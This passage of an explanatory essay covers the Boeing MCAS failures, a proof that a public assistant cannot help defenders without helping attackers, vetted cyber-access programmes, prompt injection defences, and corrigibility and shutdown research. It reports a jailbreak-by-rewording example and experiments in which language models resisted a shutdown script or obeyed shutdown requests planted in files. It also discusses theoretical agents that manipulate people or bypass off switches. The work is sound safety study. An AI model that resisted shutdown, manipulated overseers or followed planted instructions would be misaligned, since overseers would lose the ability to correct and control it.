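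Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but MCAS can switch off when they disagree, whereas a flight computer must keep producing commands. A 2014 Boeing email rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure if a light told the pilots about it, and the Speed Trim light could do that without adding anything unfamiliar to the cockpit. At the invented failure rate above, two independent sensors would both start giving false readings in the same hour once in ten billion hours. In practice this would happen more often, because ice or a maintenance mistake can affect both sensors.

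The FAA approved the revised aircraft, so a design could meet both the limit on MCAS's power and the handling rules, even though Boeing had increased that power to satisfy those rules.

Boeing could also have added a lesson on MCAS for pilots and stayed well within its training target. That target allowed up to 16 hours of computer lessons, and the FAA estimated that the course it approved in 2016 would take about two.

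The last row of the table is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that, after two crashes, the FAA required simulator training to help pilots respond to MCAS failures. That requirement does not show that every safe MAX would have needed the training. On 30 January 2019, while revising MCAS after the first crash, Boeing argued for Level A training. The FAA replied on 1 March that the changes might not qualify for Level A and that Boeing had originally proposed Level B. In April, a month after the second crash, an FAA board still proposed Level B for the revised system in a draft report.

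The FAA would therefore probably have accepted a safer MCAS without simulator training. It is less certain that this would have been the right decision, because the FAA had already misjudged the aircraft once. But the revised MCAS depends much less on a pilot reacting within seconds, so simulator practice matters less. The crashes therefore look like a failure of execution, in which a better design could have succeeded under the same constraint.

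### Root cause or pressure

Some people would still call the training target the root cause. The House committee concludes that it "undermined appropriate pilot training requirements" and gave managers a reason to play down risks. Boeing announced in 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided. When a colleague raised the possibility of simulator training in 2017, the chief technical pilot wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and he talked at least one airline out of it. Without the target, Boeing would have had less reason to leave MCAS out of the manual, and the Lion Air crew might have known what was pushing the plane's nose down.

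This explains the poor disclosure better than it explains the reliance on a single sensor. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if one sensor failed. In June 2016 colleagues discussed what a faulty reading would do, and one wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting then decided that no redesign was necessary, because other systems would also react to the fault. The reasons given in these exchanges were technical and did not involve training.

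The warning about disagreeing sensors failed because of an ordinary software mistake. Boeing had meant the warning to be standard, but the software connected it to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working warning. Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

Simulator training alone might not have saved the two flights either. Instructors could have covered only the failures they knew about, and even the FAA official responsible for the manual did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

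Competent oversight might have caught the problem. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked parts of the design on the agency's behalf. At least four of those employees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violation of FAA rules. The committee takes this as evidence that the rules were flawed, and it probably is. But a standard of proof weak enough to let bad designs through does not stop anyone from building a good one.

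Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors rather than blaming the target or the software alone. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports their conclusion that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. These included poor maintenance and poor performance by the crew, according to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019). FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended its design by saying that pilots could switch MCAS off by following an established procedure. The crew with the third pilot did so, but a safe design should not depend on a third pilot happening to be in the cockpit.

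### Who gets excused

The training target still left engineers and managers with choices, so blaming it puts too much of the responsibility on the executives who chose it. The engineers could have used the second sensor, and their managers could have asked what would happen if the first one failed. Teal told the committee that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers, but the training target did not prevent him from finding out these facts himself.

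The wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong repair. If Boeing had dropped the target but kept the old MCAS, the system could still have pushed the nose down because of one bad sensor, leaving the crew to recover the aircraft. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But if Boeing had only repaired MCAS, the target would still have given managers a reason to reject the next safety feature that might require training, as they had rejected synthetic airspeed in 2013.

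## Asking a public AI assistant to help defenders and never attackers

The same list of hostile tactics can help someone who expects a colleague to be hostile and someone who plans to be hostile. A public AI assistant cannot tell which of them is asking, so it may have no way to fully help the first without equipping the second. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, could have met their training target with a safer aircraft.

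Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning this and wanted to be prepared, it listed likely tactics, such as correcting someone publicly over small things. A bully could get the same list by rewording the request in this way.

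They then explained the difficulty to the model and asked for an answer that would help a sincere person and nobody else. The model replied that no answer works only for sincere people, but advice written from the target's point of view comes close. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice is less useful to a bully, but it may also be less useful to the target because it no longer includes the list of warning signs.

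Examples like these can't show whether a cleverer assistant would escape the conflict, so Mattsson and colleagues built a mathematical model of it.

### A game with public advice

The model is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player loses whatever the other gains. A defender and an attacker each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and both know the payoffs. In this invented example, the defender can guard one of three places and the attacker can go to one of them. The numbers are the defender's payoffs:

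| | Attack the office | Attack the warehouse | Attack the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the office | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Guard the warehouse | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Guard the car park | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If she always guarded the office, he would attack the warehouse, so she does better to choose at random. Her best strategy is to guard each place half the time, which gives her an average of at least 2 wherever he attacks. His best strategy is to attack the office a third of the time and the warehouse two thirds of the time, which keeps her average at 2 or less.

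A person can solve a game this small by hand, but games with thousands of actions take far more computing. In the model, both players can solve systems of linear equations but may be unable to find a best strategy on their own. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that finding one is harder, in that using many processors at once speeds it up much less. The assistant has unlimited computing power and gives advice.

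Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold if the attacker can compute everything the defender can:

- Full help: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- Limited harm: in at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker compute his.
- No knowledge of the recipient: both players can get the same advice, along with everything they need to understand it.

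The limited-harm condition is very weak, since an assistant would satisfy it by leaving the attacker stuck in just one of all possible games.

### How her strategy gives away his

The proof starts from an assistant that gives full help without knowing who receives it, and follows what the attacker can do:

1. He reads the advice and computes the defender's best strategy, just as she does. In the example, he learns that she guards the office and the warehouse half the time each.
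2. He works out her average payoff against that strategy for each possible attack. It is 2 if he attacks the office, 2 if he attacks the warehouse and 3 if he attacks the car park. He wants it to be low, so he rules out the car park.
3. He divides his attacks between the office and the warehouse so that she does equally well guarding either. If one were worse for her, her best strategy would not include it. When he attacks the office with probability *q*, this means

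$$4q + 1(1-q) = 0q + 3(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The same steps work with thousands of actions. The hard part of solving a large game is finding out which actions are worth using, and her strategy shows him that. He then only has to solve linear equations, which he can do. This works in every game, so the limited-harm condition fails. (The proof leaves out games with certain ties in their payoffs, because the equations might then have more than one solution. Almost all games have no such ties.)

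Any two of the three conditions can hold together. An assistant that recognises the defender can help her fully in private without helping the attacker. An assistant that publishes the defender's strategy helps her fully without knowing who reads it. An assistant that says nothing limits harm without knowing who is asking, provided the attacker can't solve every game by himself.

Demanding all three is a formulation failure. A more intelligent assistant would not solve the problem, because the proof already gives the assistant unlimited computing power. The assistant lacks information, like the healthy computers that could not determine which of the others was faulty.

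The conflict also appears in a game where a defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets and an attacker sends his whole force, half as strong as all the guards together, to one of them. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength, which is a famous puzzle. The answer is easy to see for guards of strength 3, 5 and 8, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list of numbers. If the assistant publishes the defender's best strategy, the attacker can add up the strengths in each arrangement of guards in that strategy and check whether any of them is an equal split.

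The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can compute, which is not the same as damage. In the three-place game, a defender who follows the advice averages at least 2 even if the attacker has also read it. The danger is greater for a defender who never saw the advice, such as a coworker who doesn't know anyone is planning to upset her.

### When the assistant knows a fact

An assistant may also know something about the world that neither player does. In another of the paper's games, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one of them. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both or neither find it, each gets 1/2.

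Without advice both players guess, and each gets 1/2 on average. If the assistant tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. Half the time the attacker finds it too and she gets 1/2, and half the time he searches the wrong place and she gets 1, so her average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If the assistant tells both players, they always share the treasure and she is back to 1/2. A vague hint would not help her either, because he could use it just as well.

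However, some facts are useful to only one side. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. In A and B, only the defender's choice affects the result, and she wins if she knows which of the two it is. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he knows which it is. The defender's average payoff depends on what the assistant publishes:

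| Situation | Nothing published | Everything published | Only A and B identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C or D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Overall | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In this game the attacker gets whatever the defender does not, so identifying only A and B cuts the attacker's average payoff from 1/2 to 1/4. He can read everything the assistant publishes but can't use any of it. Advice on how to report a hostile colleague may be similar, since a bully has little use for it. But computing what to publish can be very hard, even in simple security games.

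An assistant that tries to help the defender can also leave her worse off than having no assistant. In another game, which is not zero-sum, she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an assistant, he does best with a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If an assistant wants to help her and can prove that she is strong, it will do so whenever she is, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. But when the assistant is silent, the attacker can now infer that she is weak, so he launches a major attack and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, so she would be better off if the assistant had committed in advance to revealing nothing.

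### What the model leaves out

Real conversations can last longer than one exchange, so an assistant could ask what the coworker has done so far and how it felt. A real target could easily answer, but an attacker could invent an answer, so such questions help only if lying is more trouble than the advice is worth to him.

The theorem also doesn't account for how many people of each kind ask. If 999 of 1,000 people who ask about hostile coworkers are worried targets (an invented figure), answering everyone may be the best policy, even though it sometimes helps a bully. If misuse could cut off a city's electricity, one attacker in 1,000 may be far too many to justify answering everyone.

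Most real conflicts are not zero-sum either, and no real assistant has unlimited computing power. Attackers may have other sources of help, so a refusal may deprive defenders without stopping attackers. An assistant could also give approximate advice that helps both sides less. Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure against giving such advice, because developers train and test models on how well they satisfy users' requests.

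Another approach is to keep the assistant public and put a separate filter around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also proves under these assumptions that filtering outputs can be just as hard.

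### Finding out who is asking

Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users in advance, so that the assistant doesn't have to treat them all alike. AI companies began doing this on a large scale in 2026 for cybersecurity, where people use the same skill to find flaws whether they want to repair them or exploit them.

In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model publicly. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described a programme that verifies users' identities and judges how far to trust them. In one of its examples, the ordinary model declines a request and offers safer help, while the version for verified defenders does what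 the user asked.

Not everyone agreed that such a restriction was necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", although his company was also restricting access.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use". The company's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, with fewer blocks for approved users. Approval now has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's or employer's systems, and Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids.

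Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out cyber operations in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for three kinds of user:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
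| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The same model ranges from useless to highly capable on these tasks, depending on who is using it. The challenges test the kind of operation that Red Team Access is meant for, so the many blocks under Defense Access do not show that defenders are unable to do their ordinary work.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic considers this an undercount because the survey covered only some partners. But finding flaws is not enough, and Anthropic (2026) admits that the programme has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

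### Who is left out, who is watched and who gets in anyway

Screening excludes some honest people. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, but not for Red Team Access. Organisations may wait several weeks for a decision on Red Team Access, though those that qualify get Defense Access in the meantime. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, which may deter a foreign power company from applying. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, and a small firm that only wants to protect itself may struggle to show a wider benefit.

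A company can help some of these people without giving them the model. In October Anthropic began offering free, regular security scans to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In the theorem's terms, this advises the defender privately. Anthropic still has to make sure the results reach each project's real maintainers.

Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though it plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes users as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. Security researchers may have good reason to object, because their work can reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

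*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI told some vetted users it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Users objected that OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use their data only to prevent abuse.

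Finally, an attacker can pose as a defender or borrow a defender's access. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to it, partly because one member worked for a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group had not used it for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic had found no sign that its own systems were affected. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who said a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He said a leak became more likely as Anthropic added more people.

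The companies have tightened their checks since then. OpenAI requires vetted users to have logins that resist phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their passwords. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it limited the model to a small number of vetted customers and added further identity checks and monitoring. But even a perfect identity check can't show what somebody intends to do. Looser admission rules would exclude fewer honest researchers but create more vetted accounts that an attacker could use.

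### Instructions hidden in documents

AI models face a similar problem when they read documents. A model must obey its user, but it should treat anything in a document that looks like an instruction as part of the document. For example, an assistant that ranks job applications should not follow instructions that an applicant wrote into an application. The same sentence may be a legitimate command or a stranger's attempt to take control of the model, depending on who wrote it.

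Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's text through a separate channel and never run it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, explains that current language models have no such boundary. They receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

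This is an expert judgement about current models and has not been proved. Developers can mark which text is data, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, and try to detect suspicious text. These measures make the attacks harder, but David C warns against products that claim to stop them altogether. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can always reword the attack.

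He recommends assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and limiting what it can then do. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should decide which actions are possible. He cites a rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading an email from a stranger could summarise it but not open private files or send payments, because the stranger is not allowed to. Web browsers restrict a website's code in the same way.

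This changes the requirement from "the model never obeys a stranger" to "a stranger can do little harm even if the model obeys". Engineers can meet the new requirement with tools they already understand, but the assistant becomes less useful. For example, the rule forbids it from reading invoices and paying them without supervision, so a person has to approve each payment. David C accepts that some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and suggests that language models may be the wrong tool for them.

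## Building an AI that pursues a goal and still accepts being switched off

A person who has to approve each payment can refuse a bad one. An AI agent that works for days without supervision needs another safeguard, an off switch. But as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't do its work afterward.

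*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and pass this behaviour on to any new systems it builds. MIRI, the research institute where most of these researchers worked, said in its announcement *New paper* (2014) that nobody had yet shown that any proposed design met all these demands.

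The philosopher Elliott Thornley later set a narrower task. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for a powerful agent that:

- shuts down when somebody presses the button
- does not try to prevent or cause a press
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that does nothing satisfies the first two demands, but developers would then build useful agents that don't meet them. An agent that always did what people wanted would satisfy all three, but Thornley expects such an agent to be hard to build and looks for a safeguard that works even for agents that don't always do what people want.

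### Why the agent interferes with the button

Suppose an agent values continuing to work at 10 and stopping at 2, and expects a press with probability 0.5. ("Values" and "prefers" are shorthand here for how the agent chooses.) It can leave the button alone, or try to change the chance of a press:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
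| Try to prevent a press | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 |
| Try to cause a press | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 |

The agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, and would still do so as long as this lowered its payoff by less than 3.2. If it valued stopping at 10 and continuing at 2, it would try to get the button pressed. The agent lacks a reason to interfere only if it values stopping and continuing equally.

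Thornley's First Theorem extends this to agents that don't calculate expected values at all. It covers any agent that meets six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
2. *Backward Induction*: it predicts what would follow each action, including its own next choice, and judges the action by that.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: if two histories differ only in whether it tried to influence the button, it finds them equally good.
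4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between prospects it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
5. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

The theorem covers situations where the agent's action changes only the chance that the button is pressed. If the agent prefers what happens without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. Backward Induction makes the agent treat each action as a gamble between continuing and stopping. Conditions 3 to 5 ensure that the choice of action doesn't affect how good continuing is or how good stopping is. The gambles then differ only in their odds, and by Better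 Chances the agent picks the one most likely to give the outcome it prefers.

An agent with no preference about the button escapes this theorem, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be like that. It adds a condition called *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Consider an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length of life is the same. If it finds three facts in a short life and two in a long one equally good, it must prefer four in a short life to two in a long one. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

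The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to control the button. In Thornley's example, a patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to control the button.

Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button is the obvious way to break the third condition, but Thornley doubts that anyone could trust the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks that its trainers thought of, and could still build a decoy button, copy itself or talk people out of pressing the button. Its dislike of interfering might also be too weak to stop it when it has more to gain than it ever did in training.

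If designers may build only agents that satisfy all these conditions, the task looks like a formulation failure. But the theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the conditions, so designers could look for one that a useful agent could break. Thornley went through the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly break.

### Compensation, or an agent that wants to stop

An early idea, from Stuart Armstrong, was to compensate the agent for shutting down by correcting its values so that it stays indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. In the example, the agent would get an extra 8 for stopping. The correction has to vary with the situation, so the agent violates Option Set Independence. Thornley sees some promise in this, but notes that Soares and his co-authors had found several ways such agents still aren't safe to switch off.

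Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, would drop the requirement that the agent never cause the button to be pressed. Their agent wants to shut down, so if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. But as the First Theorem predicts, if the agent can't reach the button, it has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing it, perhaps by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

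### Preferences with gaps

Somebody may be unable to choose between becoming a surgeon and becoming a pianist, and still be unable to choose if the surgeon's salary rises by £10. This person is not indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the extra £10. Decision theorists call this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*, and Thornley has explored agents that have such gaps, which violate Completeness. A fact-finding agent with these gaps could prefer five facts to four in lives of the same length, but have no preference within any of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one.

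In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an attempt to build such agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The training rewarded the agents for varying the length of the game. They learned to choose short and long games with nearly equal probability, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

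This is a problem because longer games are often better. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100 (invented figures). An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100, while an agent with gaps presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

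The agent with gaps also delays the end of half its games when it can do so without giving anything up. The gap is meant to remove its reason to sacrifice anything for a delay, which is a weaker guarantee than that it will leave the button alone.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may also accept a shutdown if it doesn't know exactly what people want. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a machine has a plan and can carry it out, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 3 on average, because the person approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the machine waits.

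Such a machine can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem covers only situations where interfering with the button changes nothing but the chance of a press. In the off-switch game, a press indicates that the plan is bad, so a machine that disables the button will carry out bad plans as well as good ones.

The machine has less reason to wait for the person's decision if it is fairly confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once gives an average of 8. If the person decides wrongly one time in five, waiting gives an average of 7.

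Private information causes a different problem, even if the person is perfectly rational. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

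| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with the old system should refuse, because running the code would give −1 on average. A user with the new system should approve, for an average of 2. Overall this gives 1. But suppose the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The average rises to

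$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

An assistant whose only goal is what is best for the user will therefore sometimes bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less often. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide with both facts and get 2 on average. But telling the user takes time, and their model doesn't include any penalty for using human attention.

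### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent that simply maximises one stream of reward cannot be corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include an off switch, a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward, and catastrophes that the reward wrongly counts as good. The proposed agent has five separate objectives, in this order:

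1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, with weights so far apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. In the file example, task scores lie between −5 and 5, so acting without permission gains at most 10. Waiting scores 1 on obedience, the first objective, and acting scores −1. Waiting therefore always scores higher overall if obedience has more than five times the weight of the task, or somewhat more than that once the other objectives are included. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, whatever each side knows. This breaks Thornley's third condition, because interference itself now affects the agent's score.

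Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar design. They find the task impossible if the value of a shutdown doesn't depend on whether the person asked for one. Their agent prefers to stop when told to stop and to continue when told to continue, and it gives this instruction absolute priority over its other work. They admit such a preference is hard to learn from data.

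Obedience also has drawbacks. In the file example, an assistant that always waits and can't send messages scores 1 instead of 7/4. Ranking obedience absolutely above the task could also make an agent neglect its work, since even a tiny improvement in the reliability of its off switch would matter more than finishing any task.

Obedience does not guarantee a good result either, because a person may approve a harmful plan. Nayebi proves that people will be no worse off on average if shutting down is harmless and they always stop the agent when they expect its plan to be worse than a shutdown. The proof uses a result from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether it and all its subagents actually shut down, so an agent that stops but leaves a copy running does not count as shut down.

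Developers would have to train the five objectives into the agent, and the training would be imperfect. Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, which falls as the training errors get smaller, and regards the remaining difficulty as the ordinary problem of collecting enough good data. But Thornley's doubts about training apply here, because developers can't yet tell whether an agent has learned the general objective or a list of examples. Nayebi also uses the halting problem to prove that if an attacker can modify the agent, no procedure can determine in every case whether the modified version will stay corrigible, and shows that a time limit makes the check possible.

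### What the agent prefers once somebody asks it to stop

Thorstad thinks the First Theorem leaves out the most important event, which is a person asking the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. The dog's *unconditional* preference is to eat, and its preference *conditional* on the command is to let go. He argues that the theorem describes only unconditional preferences.

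A request to stop could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose it convinces the agent from the first example that continuing has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent would rather stop and get 2. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike disobeying them, which breaks the third condition without any special training about buttons.

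This is a good answer to Thornley's first demand but a weaker one to his second. A dog that obeys commands may still learn to eat where its owner can't see it. An agent that would rather continue but will stop if asked has a reason to keep people from asking, and the theorem applies to it before anyone asks. But an agent that cares about the outcome would want the warning. So whether Thorstad's reply succeeds depends on how much future agents will care about the people they work for. He thinks that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that these agents will hardly care at all, not just that they will be imperfect.

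Thorstad's other objection is that an agent that resists shutdown would not necessarily destroy humanity. An agent that resists shutdown to finish some paperwork is only a nuisance. To infer an existential threat, one also has to show that agents will resist even when their actions are leading to a catastrophe that would ruin many of their own goals. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things.

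He makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, so training gives no guidance in unfamiliar situations. But an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

Thorstad is right that these premises need their own defence, though he has not shown that they are false. People also need a working off switch for much smaller disasters. He calls the coins that an agent with gaps fails to collect a *safety tax*. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the same uncertainty about how much agents would otherwise resist being switched off.

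### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues tested this with existing language models. According to Thorstad, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

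Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

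In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the experiment. They read the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated that accepting shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished.

This is good evidence against a general wish to survive, but the theorem does not assume one. An agent whose only goal is to finish its maths problems still has a reason to keep running. The effect of clearer instructions supports Thorstad's point about conditional preferences. However, a model that obeys in every test does not refute the theorem, since it may lack a preference about shutdown or break one of the theorem's conditions. The tests can't show which of these is true, or whether the model would behave the same way with more at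 stake than a few maths problems.

### Knowing who is asking

To obey its operator, a model has to recognise who its operator is. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave the records to seven recent models. In one version, the requests were plain text that anybody could have written. On one set of tasks, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 47.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed 23% of the time.

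They then hid similar requests in files that the models read while working. The right response to these is to carry on. Qwen stopped for none of the 32 hidden requests, Fable 5 for one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed real requests, for 26. A model that obeys its operator is likely to obey strangers too if it can't check who sent a request.

Signatures solve much of this problem, as they did for computers that might receive false messages from one another. In the main experiment, models could check whether a request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to stop 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. On the tasks above, Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to 0%, and Qwen's fell to 11.7%.

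Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. One of them, Kimi K3, explained that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Models may not report their real reasons. The test also covers only the first of Thornley's demands. It gave the models no shutdown button to disable and nobody to dissuade from pressing one.

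## Aligning AI with human values as a problem to be solved once

Researchers use *alignment* to mean, roughly, that an AI system acts in accordance with human values. This is much harder to check than whether an off switch stopped an agent, because people disagree about what those values are and what would count as success.

Two professors at Berkeley, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber, gave problems like this a name in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called them *wicked*, in the sense of tricky rather than immoral, and contrasted them with *tame* problems such as solving an equation. Four of the ten properties they listed matter most here:

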